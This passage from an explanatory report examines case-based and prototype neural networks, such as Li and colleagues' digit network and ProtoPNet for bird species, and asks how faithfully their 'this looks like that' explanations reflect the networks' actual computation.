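# Case-based reasoning in neural networks and the faithfulness of their self-explanations

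## Case-based reasoning and what it means for an explanation to be faithful

Case-based reasoning means deciding about a new case by comparing it with cases whose outcomes are known. In artificial intelligence, the term covers programs that store solved problems and use the most similar one to answer a new problem. More recently, researchers have built neural networks that work in the same way. Such a network classifies a photograph by measuring its similarity to a set of learned examples, called prototypes, and displays those examples as the reason for its answer. For example, the reason given for identifying a bird's species might be that it looks like another bird of that species.

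Most neural networks return only a label, so anyone who wants a reason has to reconstruct one afterwards. A network that decides by comparison already contains comparisons that could serve as an explanation, but it is harder to establish whether they show a person how the network reached its answer.

### Reasoning from cases before deep learning

Kolodner (1992), in *An Introduction to Case-Based Reasoning*, describes a doctor who sees a patient with an unusual combination of symptoms. If the doctor has treated someone similar, he will probably remember that patient and propose the same diagnosis, which saves him from deriving it again. He still has to check that it fits the new patient. A car mechanic facing an unusual fault does much the same. The review *Case-Based Reasoning* traces the approach to Schank and Abelson's 1977 work on "scripts", the remembered outlines of familiar situations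 such as a visit to a restaurant.

PROTOS, a program Kolodner uses as an example, works much like the later neural networks. It diagnoses hearing disorders by finding the stored case that best matches a new patient and giving the patient that case's diagnosis. For one patient, it started from the category "cochlear-age" and compared the patient with the most typical case there, which matched poorly. A link labelled "notch-at-4k" connected that case to another with the diagnosis "cochlear-age-and-noise". The patient had the notch, so PROTOS followed the link and found that the second case matched well. An audiologist can check every step because the cases and the differences between them are described in terms audiologists use.

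Deciding which cases count as similar was already a problem. Kolodner points out that two battles can have quite different troop numbers but a similar ratio of defenders to attackers, which predicts the winner. The troop numbers are surface features and the ratio is a derived feature. In 1992, researchers did not yet know how a program could generate useful derived features without trying all of them.

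Statisticians had meanwhile studied the core of the idea. *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (Cover and Hart, 1967) analyses the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new point the class of the closest point whose class is known. A common variant takes a vote among the closest few. Cover (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalls the main result that, given unlimited examples, the rule errs at most twice as often as the best possible classifier. If the best classifier is wrong 5% of the time, the rule is wrong at most 10% of the time. That is a strong guarantee for such a simple rule, but real datasets are finite, and the rule's accuracy on them depends heavily on how closeness is measured. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, note that case-based programs typically retrieve their cases by nearest neighbours and that success can depend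 heavily on the weight each feature gets.

Keane and Kenny also report that practitioners often claim these systems have a "natural" transparency because human experts sometimes reason from precedents too. Researchers have not always tested this claim on users at any length. One test comes from Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015), in *The Bayesian Case Model*. Their model sorts data into clusters and describes each cluster by a prototype, which is a real item from the data, and a short list of the features that matter. It learns the clusters, prototypes and lists jointly. On a listed feature, the prior favors the prototype's value, giving it a weight of λ(1 + c) and every other value a weight of λ. With λ = 1 and c = 50, the prototype's value starts with 51 times the weight of any other. On unlisted features, all values start with equal weight. From a collection of recipes, the model formed a chili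 cluster with "Generic Chili Recipe" as the prototype and beer, chili powder and tomato as the defining ingredients.

Kim and colleagues then asked 24 people to assign 16 recipes each to clusters from the ingredients alone. For half of the questions, people saw the ingredients of each cluster's prototype. For the other half, they saw each cluster's top ingredients according to latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard model that describes a cluster by probabilities. People answered correctly 85.9% of the time with the prototypes and 71.3% with the top ingredients. They took about as long with either format and stated no significant preference, so they seem not to have noticed that they did better with the prototypes.

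This is decent evidence that a good example helps people grasp a category, but the study was small, its subject was easy, and it did not test whether people understood how a classifier had reached a particular answer. To get a class label, Kim and colleagues pass each item's mixture of clusters to a separate classifier, so the prototype is only indirectly connected to the prediction.

### Encoders, latent spaces and class scores

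Recipes have features that people can read, but a photograph is a grid of pixel values. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) observe in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* that nearest-neighbour methods tend to do badly on raw pixels, so they had a neural network learn what to compare.

The encoder (or backbone) does this. It is a stack of layers that turns an input into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. Li and colleagues' encoder for handwritten digits turns a 784-pixel image into 40 numbers. The latent space is the space of all such lists. Two images lie close together in it when their lists are nearly the same, and training shapes the encoder so that closeness helps tell classes apart. In Kolodner's terms the numbers are derived features, but nobody chose them and they have no labels like "notch-at-4k".

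A prototype in such a network is a stored vector in the latent space, and the network compares each new input with it. Li and colleagues require a prototype to be very close or identical to the encoding of an actual training example. This sense of the word matters here because it lets someone put a picture next to the vector, though elsewhere in machine learning a prototype can be the average of several examples. In networks that compare parts of images, the encoder keeps a coarse grid with one vector, called a latent patch, for each position, and the prototype stands for a part, such as a head or a wing. Each comparison produces a similarity score, which rises as the distance between the two vectors falls.

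The network then has to get from similarities to a class. It takes a weighted sum of them for each class, and that sum is the class's logit. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. If $v_k$ is the logit of class $k$, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{v_k}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}$$

With three species and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. Adding the same amount to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between the logits. A high score for one species therefore means little without the scores for the others.

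### Faithful and plausible explanations

Li and colleagues wrote that their network's explanations are "loyal to what the network actually computes" because the network learns its prototypes during training and uses the distances to them when it classifies. They contrasted this with post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces for a finished model and which may have no such connection. Explanations that are loyal in this sense are usually called faithful, and this report uses that term.

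*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the standard discussion of faithfulness. It is an opinion paper about language systems, but its definitions also apply to images. It defines an explanation as faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and as plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a text generator attached to a classifier and trained on explanations written by people will produce fluent, sensible reasons, but nothing in its training makes those reasons reflect what the classifier did.

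Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse a plausible explanation with a faithful one. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that he takes for the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is persuasive but false, he may be worse off than with no explanation.

They also show why finding that people work better with an explanation is not enough to establish that the explanation is faithful. A system could highlight words in a text as the supposed grounds for its answer, but pick random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Similarly, the recipe study measured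 what prototypes do for people, which is worth knowing but does not show whether the explanations are faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that when a network with built-in explanations is called "inherently interpretable", researchers should check that claim with the same tests they apply to post-hoc methods. They cite the example of attention, a mechanism that weights the parts of an input. Some researchers had treated the weights as a ready-made explanation, but later work cast doubt on that.

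Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation only approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information and will not match that reasoning for some inputs. Anyone who looks for a counterexample can therefore expect to find one, and calling every method "not faithful" is of little use. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, or even a single input. A method might fail on question answering but be good enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews. They do not say how to measure the degree of faithfulness or how much would be enough, and they leave both questions to the field as a challenge.

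This argument applies only partly to prototype networks. The distance between an input and a prototype is the number the network actually used, so reporting it involves no approximation. The explanation loses information at the next step, when it replaces a long list of unlabelled numbers with a picture and the words "looks like".

### Five claims in one sentence

The standard explanation from these networks has the form "this region looks like that training example, so the class is X." It contains five separate claims.

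1. The prototype takes part in the calculation.
2. The picture shown is what the prototype stands for.
3. The highlighted region produced the match.
4. The match rests on features that a viewer would see.
5. The matches shown are enough to determine the prediction.

A photograph of a clay-colored sparrow in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the differences. The paper's network, ProtoPNet, compares parts of images with prototypes. The photograph's best-matching patch has a similarity score of 3.954 for a prototype of a clay-colored sparrow's head, while the best score for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head is 1.447. The explanation is that the head in the photograph looks like the prototypical clay-colored sparrow's head, so the bird is a clay-colored sparrow.

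The prototype takes part in the calculation here by design, since the network multiplies the 3.954 by a weight and adds the product to the logit. Li and colleagues' argument for loyalty supports this same claim. The claim would be false if someone had taken an ordinary classifier and searched the training photographs afterwards for a similar head. The two heads might really look alike, but the classifier would never have compared them.

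The prototype itself is a vector, but the viewer sees a rectangle cut from a training photograph. If the rectangle shows a head with some foliage behind it, the vector may encode mostly foliage. In that case, the score of 3.954 would still be genuine, but the viewer would be wrong about what the network had compared the bird with.

The explanation can also be wrong about where the match arose. A heat map over the new photograph marks the sparrow's head, but the encoder's layers mix information from neighbouring areas, so the vector at that grid position can depend on pixels outside the marked region. If streaks on the sparrow's back had raised the score, the match would rest on something that any birdwatcher can see, but the highlight would be in the wrong place.

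The reverse can also happen. The head may really have produced the score, but through its overall brown tone or the lighting, while the viewer assumes the stripes did it. The score of 3.954 does not distinguish the two.

Finally, even if everything so far holds, the two head scores do not determine the answer. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each of 200 species, so a viewer who sees one match for each of two sparrows sees very little of the sum. If each match counts with weight 1 towards its own species and not at all towards the others, the clay-colored sparrow leads by 2.507 on the head scores. If the Brewer's sparrow scored 0.3 higher on each of the nine other pairs of prototypes, it would gain 2.7 and win. Another photograph with the same two head scores could therefore get a different label.

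The literature on these networks reports such failures separately. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 papers on networks with part prototypes and lists three of these failures as separate open problems: matches that the model does not explain, regions that are spatially misaligned, and prototypes without human meaning. Fixing one does not necessarily fix the others. For example, a better-placed heat map does not show whether colour or shape drove the match.

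The claim about what a viewer would see belongs in a list about faithfulness because "looks like" has no meaning until somebody interprets it. If most people take the sparrow explanation to mean that the stripes matched, then to them it claims that the stripes matter to the network. Finding out whether people read it this way requires asking them, but an experimenter can test whether the stripes do matter by changing the stripes and recording what happens to the score. That test does not rely on human judgement of faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg want to exclude because, they argue, people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, and asking them measures plausibility.

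## A network that compares whole images with prototypes

The network that Li and colleagues described as loyal to its own calculation compares a whole image with a small set of prototypes and derives the class from the distances. The calculation after the encoder is short. Li and colleagues printed the distances and weights behind one prediction, for a handwritten 6, so readers can check the explanation against the arithmetic.

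### From an image to a class

The encoder for handwritten digits has four convolutional layers, each of which slides small filters over its input and roughly halves the height and width. The layers reduce a 28 × 28 image to a 2 × 2 grid with ten numbers at each position, and the network joins these into a single vector $z$ of 40 numbers. Each comparison covers the whole image, so the network cannot match the loop of a 6 with one prototype and its stem with another.

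The prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_m$ are vectors of the same length as $z$. The digit network has 15 of them. For each one, it calculates the squared distance

$$d_j = \lVert z - p_j \rVert^2$$

by subtracting one vector from the other number by number, squaring the differences and adding them up. Identical vectors have a distance of 0.

A matrix $W$ then supplies one weight for every pairing of a class with a prototype. The logit of class $k$ is

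$$v_k = \sum_j W_{kj}\, d_j$$

and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The weights here multiply distances, so the signs run the opposite way from a network that adds up similarities. A prototype that represents a class needs a negative weight for it. The class then loses little when the image is close to the prototype and a lot when it is far away.

In the simplest version, each class has one prototype and $W$ is fixed at minus the identity matrix, so each class's logit is minus the distance to its prototype. For example, if three classes have invented distances of 0.5, 2 and 4, their logits are −0.5, −2 and −4. The exponentials of these logits are about 0.607, 0.135 and 0.018. Dividing each by their sum, 0.760, gives probabilities of about 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. The class of the nearest prototype always has the highest probability in this version, so naming that prototype is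 enough to establish the label.

The probability indicates resemblance less reliably. If the distances were 10.5, 12 and 14, the gaps between the logits would be the same and the first class would still have a probability of 0.80, even though the image would be far from every prototype.

Li and colleagues fixed $W$ only in this special case. In general, they let the network learn $W$ during training because it is hard to know in advance how many prototypes each class needs. Every distance can then affect every class.

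The network also has a decoder, a second stack of layers that turns a vector of 40 numbers back into an image. The encoder and decoder together form an autoencoder, a standard design in which the decoder learns to rebuild an image from its encoding. A prototype is also a vector of 40 numbers, so the decoder can turn it into an image too. Users see this image, but the network does not use it to calculate the label.

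### What the training rewards

Li and colleagues trained all the parts together to reduce a sum of four terms:

$$L = E + \lambda R + \lambda_1 R_1 + \lambda_2 R_2$$

The first, $E$, is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for wrong answers. It is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, averaged over the training images. In the invented example, it would be 0.23 if the first class were correct and 3.73 if the third were. $R$ is the squared difference between each image and the decoder's reconstruction of it, also averaged over the training images.

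The other two terms connect the prototypes to the training images:

$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_i \lVert p_j - f(x_i) \rVert^2 \qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_j \lVert f(x_i) - p_j \rVert^2$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the encoding of training image $x_i$. $R_1$ measures the distance from each prototype to the nearest encoded image, and $R_2$ measures the distance from each encoded image to the nearest prototype. Each term prevents a problem that the other allows. If all 15 prototypes sat exactly on the encoding of one image, $R_1$ would be zero, but $R_2$ would be large because most images would have no prototype nearby. If 14 prototypes covered the data well and the last one lay far from every encoded image, that last prototype would raise $R_1$ but have almost no effect on $R_2$.

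Neither term uses the class labels, so $R_2$ is just as low when an image of a 4 lies near a prototype that looks like a 9. Only $E$ discourages that.

For the digits, Li and colleagues set all three multipliers to 0.05. Finding the nearest of 55,000 training images at every step would be slow, so $R_1$ pulls each prototype towards the nearest encoded image in the current random batch of 250. The prototypes should therefore end up close to the encodings of real images, but they need not match any of them exactly.

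Li and colleagues tested the effects of $R_1$ and $R_2$ with computer-rendered images of cars, each car seen from 11 angles. The network had to identify the angle using 11 prototypes. With both terms, the decoder produced recognisable cars. When they removed $R_1$, or both terms, its output no longer looked like real images. When they removed only $R_2$, some prototypes were similar to each other, and the set no longer represented the full range of inputs.

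They judged these results by looking at the drawings, which seems reasonable for differences this plain. The experiment matters for the claim of faithfulness because, without $R_1$, the network still classifies by measuring distances to its prototypes and multiplying them by $W$. An explanation that cites those distances would be as faithful as before, in the sense that it reports numbers the network used, but the user would be looking at an unrecognizable picture, since whether the prototypes look like anything depends on the training.

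### Accuracy

On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the prototype network was almost as accurate as similar networks without a prototype layer, despite a common worry at the time that an interpretable network would be less accurate. It classified 99.22% of the 10,000 test images correctly, one image fewer than a plain convolutional network of similar size (99.23%). A version that kept the decoder but replaced the prototype layer with an ordinary one reached 99.24%.

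On the cars, it scored 93.5%, against 94.2% for a network without the decoder and the prototype layer. The test set has only 154 images, so this gap is also a difference of one image. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, it scored 89.95%, within the 87.6% to 92.5% range that the dataset's website listed for comparable networks.

These results show that the prototype layer barely reduced accuracy on small, clean images with ten or eleven classes. They are weak evidence about harder tasks, since almost any reasonable network does well on MNIST.

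### Classification by exclusion

The reason for an answer is harder to state when $W$ is learned. Each of the 15 digit prototypes looks like some digit when decoded, and 14 have their most negative weight for that digit. The prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of −25.66 for class 0, and the one that looks like a 4 has −21.75 for class 4. An image far from the 0 prototype therefore gets a much lower score for class 0. Li and colleagues explain that the network generally gets the right answer because the image's distance from some prototype it does not resemble greatly lowers the score of each wrong class, which leaves the right class with a comparatively high score.

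People describe the network differently when they explain a single prediction. A caption in the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) has it classifying an image as a 6 "because it looks like the three prototypes of handwritten 6's". In the example that Li and colleagues printed, the three smallest distances do belong to the three prototypes that look like 6s, and class 6 gets a probability of 99.99%. Multiplying the printed distances by the printed weights gives the logits for class 6 and for the runner-up, class 0:

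| What the prototype looks like | Distance | Weight for class 6 | Effect on class 6 | Weight for class 0 | Effect on class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 6 | 0.29 | −11.12 | −3.22 | −5.52 | −1.60 |
| Second 6 | 0.41 | −10.56 | −4.33 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Third 6 | 0.15 | −11.20 | −1.68 | −0.18 | −0.03 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 1.82 | 1.27 | −25.66 | −17.96 |
| The other eleven together | 0.88 to 1.69 | | 32.29 | | 29.54 |
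| Logit | | | 24.33 | | 10.18 |

The three prototypes of a 6 lower the logit of class 6 by about 9, because their distances are short but not zero and are multiplied by weights of around −11. The logit reaches 24 only because the other twelve prototypes all have positive weights for class 6 and most of them are far away.

The softmax uses only the differences between logits, so it is fairer to break down the lead of class 6 over class 0, which is about 14. The three 6 prototypes reduce that lead by about 8. The 0 prototype increases it by about 19, and the other eleven prototypes partly cancel out, adding about 3 in total. By this breakdown, the network preferred 6 to 0 mainly because the image was too far from the 0 prototype.

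The resemblance to the 6s still mattered. If the image had been at a distance of 1.3 from each of the three 6s, which is about its average distance from the other twelve prototypes, the logit of class 6 would have dropped to about −9, and class 8 would have won with a logit of about 7. "It looks like these 6s" is therefore a true and necessary part of the reason, but "it does not look like that 0" is another part, and an explanation that shows only the closest prototypes omits it.

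Li and colleagues write that $R_2$ keeps the explanations faithful by forcing the network to classify with nearby prototypes. $R_2$ does bring some prototype close to each training image, but it doesn't limit $W$, so distant prototypes can still strongly affect the classification, as they did for this 6.

The exception among the 15 prototypes looks like a 2 when decoded, but its weight for class 2 is only −2.69, compared with −4.82 for class 7 and −4.14 for class 8. Moving an image closer to this prototype therefore raises its scores for 7 and 8 more than its score for 2. A user who sees the prototype among the closest matches would naturally take it as evidence for a 2. Li and colleagues do not find the weights surprising, because the drawing would look like a 7 if its tail were hidden, and like an 8 if a line joined its upper-left and lower-right ends. This may well be why the network shares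 the prototype among three classes, but it is an interpretation of a picture, and they could look for it only after seeing the weights.

A careful user could look up which classes each prototype counts against, since $W$ is the same for every image and has only 150 entries. But the short explanation people actually read leaves the weights out. Some later networks fit the short explanation better. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, 2023) describes a network in which finding a prototypical part in an image adds evidence for a class. That network can also return no answer when an image is unlike its training data, whereas a softmax over distances always produces probabilities that sum to 1.

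### What the encoder leaves unexplained

The calculation so far starts from the 15 distances, which the explanation does not account for. The test image is 0.15 from the third 6 and 0.41 from the second. Li and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that the network captures subtle differences within a class, and note that the loop of the second 6 ends more to the side, while the loops of the other two end at the bottom. The loop may have caused this gap, but slant, stroke width or the position of the digit in the frame could have produced the same distances.

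The 0.15 is the exact sum of 40 squared differences, one for each number in the vector. Listing them would be a perfectly faithful explanation but an almost useless one, because the 40 numbers have no labels.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* concedes that people may not understand the full mapping from an image to its features, but argues that they may still be able to verify by eye that the network has extracted a particular feature. That seems to me a weak check when the prototype is a whole image. Almost any two 6s look alike, so a viewer who sees the resemblance learns very little about why the distance was 0.15 rather than 0.41.

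Li and colleagues call the explanations loyal without qualification in their abstract, but they are more careful in their conclusion. There they acknowledge that the model does not fully solve the problem of transparency, and claim only that it lets people "partially trace the path of classification for a new observation". That is about right, because a user can follow every step from the 40 numbers to the label, but not the steps from the image to the 40 numbers, where most of the network's layers are.

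### The decoder problem

The user also depends on the decoder to see what a prototype is. Li and colleagues tested the decoder on their training digits and found an average squared error of 4.22 per reconstruction. Each image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, so the typical error is about 0.07 per pixel. The researchers conclude that the decoder can faithfully map the prototypes to pictures.

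The test supports this only indirectly, since it used encodings of real images and a prototype is usually not one. They extend the result to prototypes by arguing that $R_1$ keeps each prototype close to some encoding, and that a continuous decoder should draw similar pictures for very close vectors. This seems to have worked for the digits, because the drawings are sharp and mostly look like real handwriting. But continuity does not establish how close a prototype must be to an encoding, and the car experiment showed what happens without $R_1$.

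Even a good decoded image of a prototype can mislead about what the network uses. All the decoded car prototypes had the same average colour, and Li and colleagues infer that the network had learned that colour does not matter for the angle. They could be right, because if the encoder discarded colour, the decoder would minimise its squared error by producing an average colour. However, a prototype could also have an average colour because it sits in the middle of a group of encodings that do record colour. A bright red car would then be further from the prototype than a dull one, so colour would affect the distance. The decoded image would look the same in both cases, but recolouring a car and measuring the distance again would distinguish them.

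The same doubt applies to the clothing prototypes, which are drawn without stripes, collars or texture. Li and colleagues conclude that the network had learned that outline is more useful than fine detail. But the detail may be missing because the encoder discarded it, because of the prototype's position, or because the decoder failed to draw it. Only the first would support their conclusion.

Chen and colleagues, who include three of the original network's four creators, report that its decoder "fails to produce realistic prototype images" when trained on photographs. *AutoProtoNet* (2022) describes a similar difficulty in another network that uses a decoder to draw its prototypes. On CIFAR-FS, a collection of small photographs, the drawings were generally too blurry to help a person judge whether the network had learned a class well, although the photographs' low resolution probably contributed.

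Some researchers have tried to improve the decoder. Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoVAE*, warn that training can leave a prototype far from the data, where a decoder may draw it badly. They use a variational autoencoder, in which the encoder gives a mean and a spread for each image and the decoder works from a vector sampled at random from that range. The decoder is therefore trained on vectors around each encoding as well as the encoding itself. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their network reached 84.6% accuracy, against 83.9% for the same encoder with an ordinary classifier, so decoded prototypes need not reduce accuracy on photographs of that size. Blanchard (2026), in *ProtoGMVAE*, illustrates a more recent design with 30 prototypes learned from MNIST.

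A better decoder produces clearer images of the prototypes, but these are still reconstructions made by layers that don't help choose the class. Chen and colleagues removed the decoder in ProtoPNet, which replaces each prototype with the encoding of a patch from a training image and shows the user that patch.

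## ProtoPNet, which compares parts of images

Two woodpecker species can differ in little more than head pattern. ProtoPNet can detect such a difference because it compares one small region at a time. Chen and colleagues trained it on CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species that became the standard test for networks of this kind. They cropped each photograph to the bird and supplied the species label, but did not mark where the head or wings were.

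### From a photograph to a class score

One of the test photographs shows a red-bellied woodpecker. The encoder consists of the convolutional layers of an ordinary image classifier, already trained on a large general collection of photographs, and two small added layers. It turns the photograph's 224 × 224 pixels into a 7 × 7 grid of latent patches, each with 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version.

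The ten prototypes per species make 2,000 in all, and each has the same length as a latent patch. For every prototype, the network calculates the squared distance $d^2$ to each of the 49 latent patches and converts it into a similarity score:

$$s = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the fraction finite when the distance is zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, a squared distance of 0.02 gives a score of log(1.02 / 0.0201), or about 3.9, and a squared distance of 0.3 gives about 1.5. These are close to the scores of the two sparrow heads, 3.954 and 1.447. Identical vectors get the highest possible score, 9.21. As the distance grows, the score falls towards zero but never reaches zero.

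The score changes very quickly near the prototype. Increasing the squared distance by 0.01 lowers the score by about 2 when the starting distance is 0.0014, but by only about 0.03 when it is 0.30. The woodpecker's two best matches for its own species score 6.499 and 4.392, which correspond to squared distances of about 0.0014 and 0.012. The first score is about one and a half times the second, but the first match's squared distance is about nine times smaller.

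The 49 scores for one prototype form its activation map. The network passes on only the highest score, which measures how good the best match was but not where it occurred. A wing prototype has a best match even when the wing is out of view, because one of the 49 patches is always the closest.

Finally, the network multiplies each of the 2,000 scores by a weight and adds up the products for each species. Chen and colleagues liken this to a scoring sheet. They print three matches and the total for the correct species, and the same for the red-cockaded woodpecker:

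| Match | Red-bellied woodpecker | Red-cockaded woodpecker |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.499 × 1.180 = 7.669 | 2.452 × 1.046 = 2.565 |
| Second | 4.392 × 1.127 = 4.950 | 2.125 × 1.091 = 2.318 |
| Third | 3.890 × 1.108 = 4.310 | 1.945 × 1.069 = 2.079 |
| Everything else | 15.807 | 9.924 |
| Total | 32.736 | 16.886 |

The 6.499 comes from the bird's head and the 4.392 from its wing. The "everything else" row is the printed total minus the three printed products. An explanation that shows only the three matches therefore leaves out nearly half of the correct species' score. The correct species scores 15.85 higher than the red-cockaded woodpecker, which makes its predicted probability more than seven million times as high.

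### What is faithful by construction

Each logit is exactly a weighted sum of the similarity scores. The last layer adds no constant and receives no other information about the photograph, so anyone who has the scores and the weights can reproduce the prediction.

In *This Looks Better than That*, Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024) write that people can audit each step of ProtoPNet as a visible comparison followed by a product and a sum. People can inspect the product and the sum, but the comparison is visible only if the pictures show what the vectors encode, and the calculation doesn't ensure that.

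Ordinary image classifiers usually end in a weighted sum too, but of unlabelled features instead of similarity scores. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, note that the sum would be exact for any linear last layer. ProtoPNet differs in that each term measures closeness to a vector linked to a known training photograph. How much a person can learn from that closeness depends on the latent space and the prototypes, which come from training.

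### Learning the latent space

Training has three stages, which Chen and colleagues sometimes repeat in a cycle. In the first, they adjust the encoder and the prototypes together and leave the last layer's weights alone. They minimise the cross-entropy plus a multiple of each of two further costs:

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p_j \in P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z}\ \lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p_j \notin P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z}\ \lVert z - p_j \rVert^2$$

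Here $z$ runs over the latent patches of training photograph $i$, and $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes for that photograph's species. The cluster cost, Clst, is low when each photograph has at least one latent patch close to at least one of its own species' ten prototypes. The separation cost, Sep, measures how close a photograph comes to any of the other 1,990 prototypes, and its minus sign means that training increases the distance between them. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2024) lists the original multipliers as 0.8 for the cluster cost and 0.08 for the separation cost.

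Both costs use the species labels, unlike the corresponding terms in the digit network, but neither requires the matching patch to lie on the bird. If most photographs of one seabird species show open water and few of other species do, a prototype of water lowers both costs.

Chen and colleagues found that some prototypes have close matches in photographs of several species. These prototypes usually show background, and users can remove them automatically. Checking for matches in several species would miss the water prototype, because its closest matches would all come from the right species. *Diverse by Design* (2026) includes an example in which five of ProtoPNet's prototypes fall on the background.

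During this stage, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. Chen and colleagues reason that the negative weights lower a species' probability when a photograph resembles another species. The arithmetic suggests that these weights have no separate effect yet. If $S_k$ is the sum of the ten scores for species $k$ and $T$ is the sum of all 2,000 scores, the logit is

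$$v_k = S_k - 0.5\,(T - S_k) = 1.5\,S_k - 0.5\,T$$

The last term is the same for every species, so the softmax cancels it. Weights of 1.5 and 0 would give the same probabilities and training. Negative weights matter only when they differ between species, as they can in the third stage.

### Projection and its theorem

After the first stage, a prototype is a vector that may not match any photograph exactly. The second stage, projection, moves it onto the nearest latent patch from a training photograph of its own species. CUB-200-2011 has about 30 training photographs per species, each with 49 latent patches, so the search covers roughly 1,500 candidates. Each prototype is then identical to a real latent patch, so it can be visualized without a decoder.

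The match lasts only while the encoder stays the same. Willard and colleagues warn that prototypes can drift from their source photographs while the encoder is still training, so the last projection has to come after the encoder's last change.

Moving 2,000 prototypes alters the similarity scores and could change some predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that limits the damage for photographs that the network already classifies correctly. It has several conditions:

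- Each species has the same number of prototypes, $m'$.
- Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the others.
- The photograph's closest patch to each prototype is still the closest after the move.
- Each prototype moves by only a small fraction of its distance to that patch.
- The closest patch to each of the correct species' prototypes lies within a squared distance of $1 - \delta$.

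The number $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1 and also determines how far the prototypes may move. Under these conditions, the correct species' logit can fall by at most

$$\Delta_{\max} = m' \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

and any other logit can rise by at most the same amount. A prediction is therefore safe if the correct species leads by at least $2\Delta_{\max}$.

The product $(1+\delta)(2-\delta)$ is 2.25 when $\delta$ is 0.5 and approaches 2 as $\delta$ approaches 0 or 1. With ten prototypes per species, $\Delta_{\max}$ is therefore between about 6.9 and 8.1, and the required lead is between about 13.9 and 16.2. Even a lead of 13.9 makes the top species about a million times as probable as the runner-up, so the guarantee covers only very confident predictions.

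Lowering the requirement also reduces how far the prototypes may move. When $\delta$ is 0.5, the prototypes of wrong species may move by up to about 18% of their distance to the photograph's closest patch, and this limit shrinks to zero as $\delta$ approaches either end of its range. When the network first reaches projection, the weights are 1 and −0.5 rather than 1 and 0, which makes every lead one and a half times as large and raises the required lead to at least about 21.

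Predictions with smaller leads may still stay the same after projection, and researchers can check this by comparing accuracy before and after. Willard and colleagues report that projection may reduce accuracy early in training but that the effect stabilises over time. They therefore track accuracy both before and after projection to decide when to stop training.

The theorem concerns whether projection preserves the network's predictions, not whether its explanations are faithful. Even if projection caused the network to misidentify half the birds, the network would still classify each image by comparing parts of it with real training patches.

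### Making the last layer sparse

In the third stage, the encoder and the prototypes stay fixed, so each training photograph is reduced to a list of 2,000 scores. Chen and colleagues adjust only the weights that connect prototypes to species. They minimise the cross-entropy plus a penalty on the absolute size of every weight that connects a prototype to a species other than its own. These 398,000 weights start at −0.5, and the penalty pulls them towards zero. The problem is convex, so any solution that small changes can't improve is the best one overall.

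Setting the negative weights to zero makes the short explanation more accurate. With large negative weights, the network could favour one species because the bird lacked a feature typical of another, much as the digit network classified its 6 partly by exclusion. Without them, each species' score depends only on its own ten prototypes, so a list of the bird's resemblances to those prototypes accounts for the whole score.

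ProtoPNet's original training procedure penalises negative weights between a prototype and species other than its own but does not rule them out, although Elhadri and colleagues describe the final weights as constrained to be positive. Small negative weights can therefore remain and contribute to the total without appearing among the matches that the user sees.

### How a prototype gets its picture

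Projection ties each prototype to one grid position in one training photograph, but it does not determine which pixels to show. Chen and colleagues pass the photograph through the network, take the prototype's 7 × 7 activation map and enlarge it to the size of the photograph. They then crop the photograph to the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel whose value in the enlarged map is at or above the map's 95th percentile.

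The rectangle is usually larger than the grid position it represents. Five per cent of a 224 × 224 photograph is about 2,500 pixels, while one grid position corresponds to a 32 × 32 square, or about 1,000 pixels. If the highest values fall in two separate places, the rectangle also includes everything between them.

A percentile is a relative threshold, so about 5% of the pixels pass it whether the best score is 6.5 or 0.5. A highlighted area is therefore no evidence of a good match, and the user must also check the score. Li, Rudolf and colleagues add that any gradual change of colour in the heat map probably comes from enlarging the map, because the network calculated only 49 values. The method also assumes that a high score at a grid position comes from the pixels at the same place in the photograph, which need not be true.

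Chen and colleagues write that the training patch "naturally and faithfully becomes the prototype's visualization". This is true of the latent patch, which is identical to the prototype. But the rectangle of pixels comes from a separate rule that plays no part in the classification, so even this built-in explanation includes a step added after training.

### Variants

Many later networks keep the general scheme and replace one part of it. A common replacement is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

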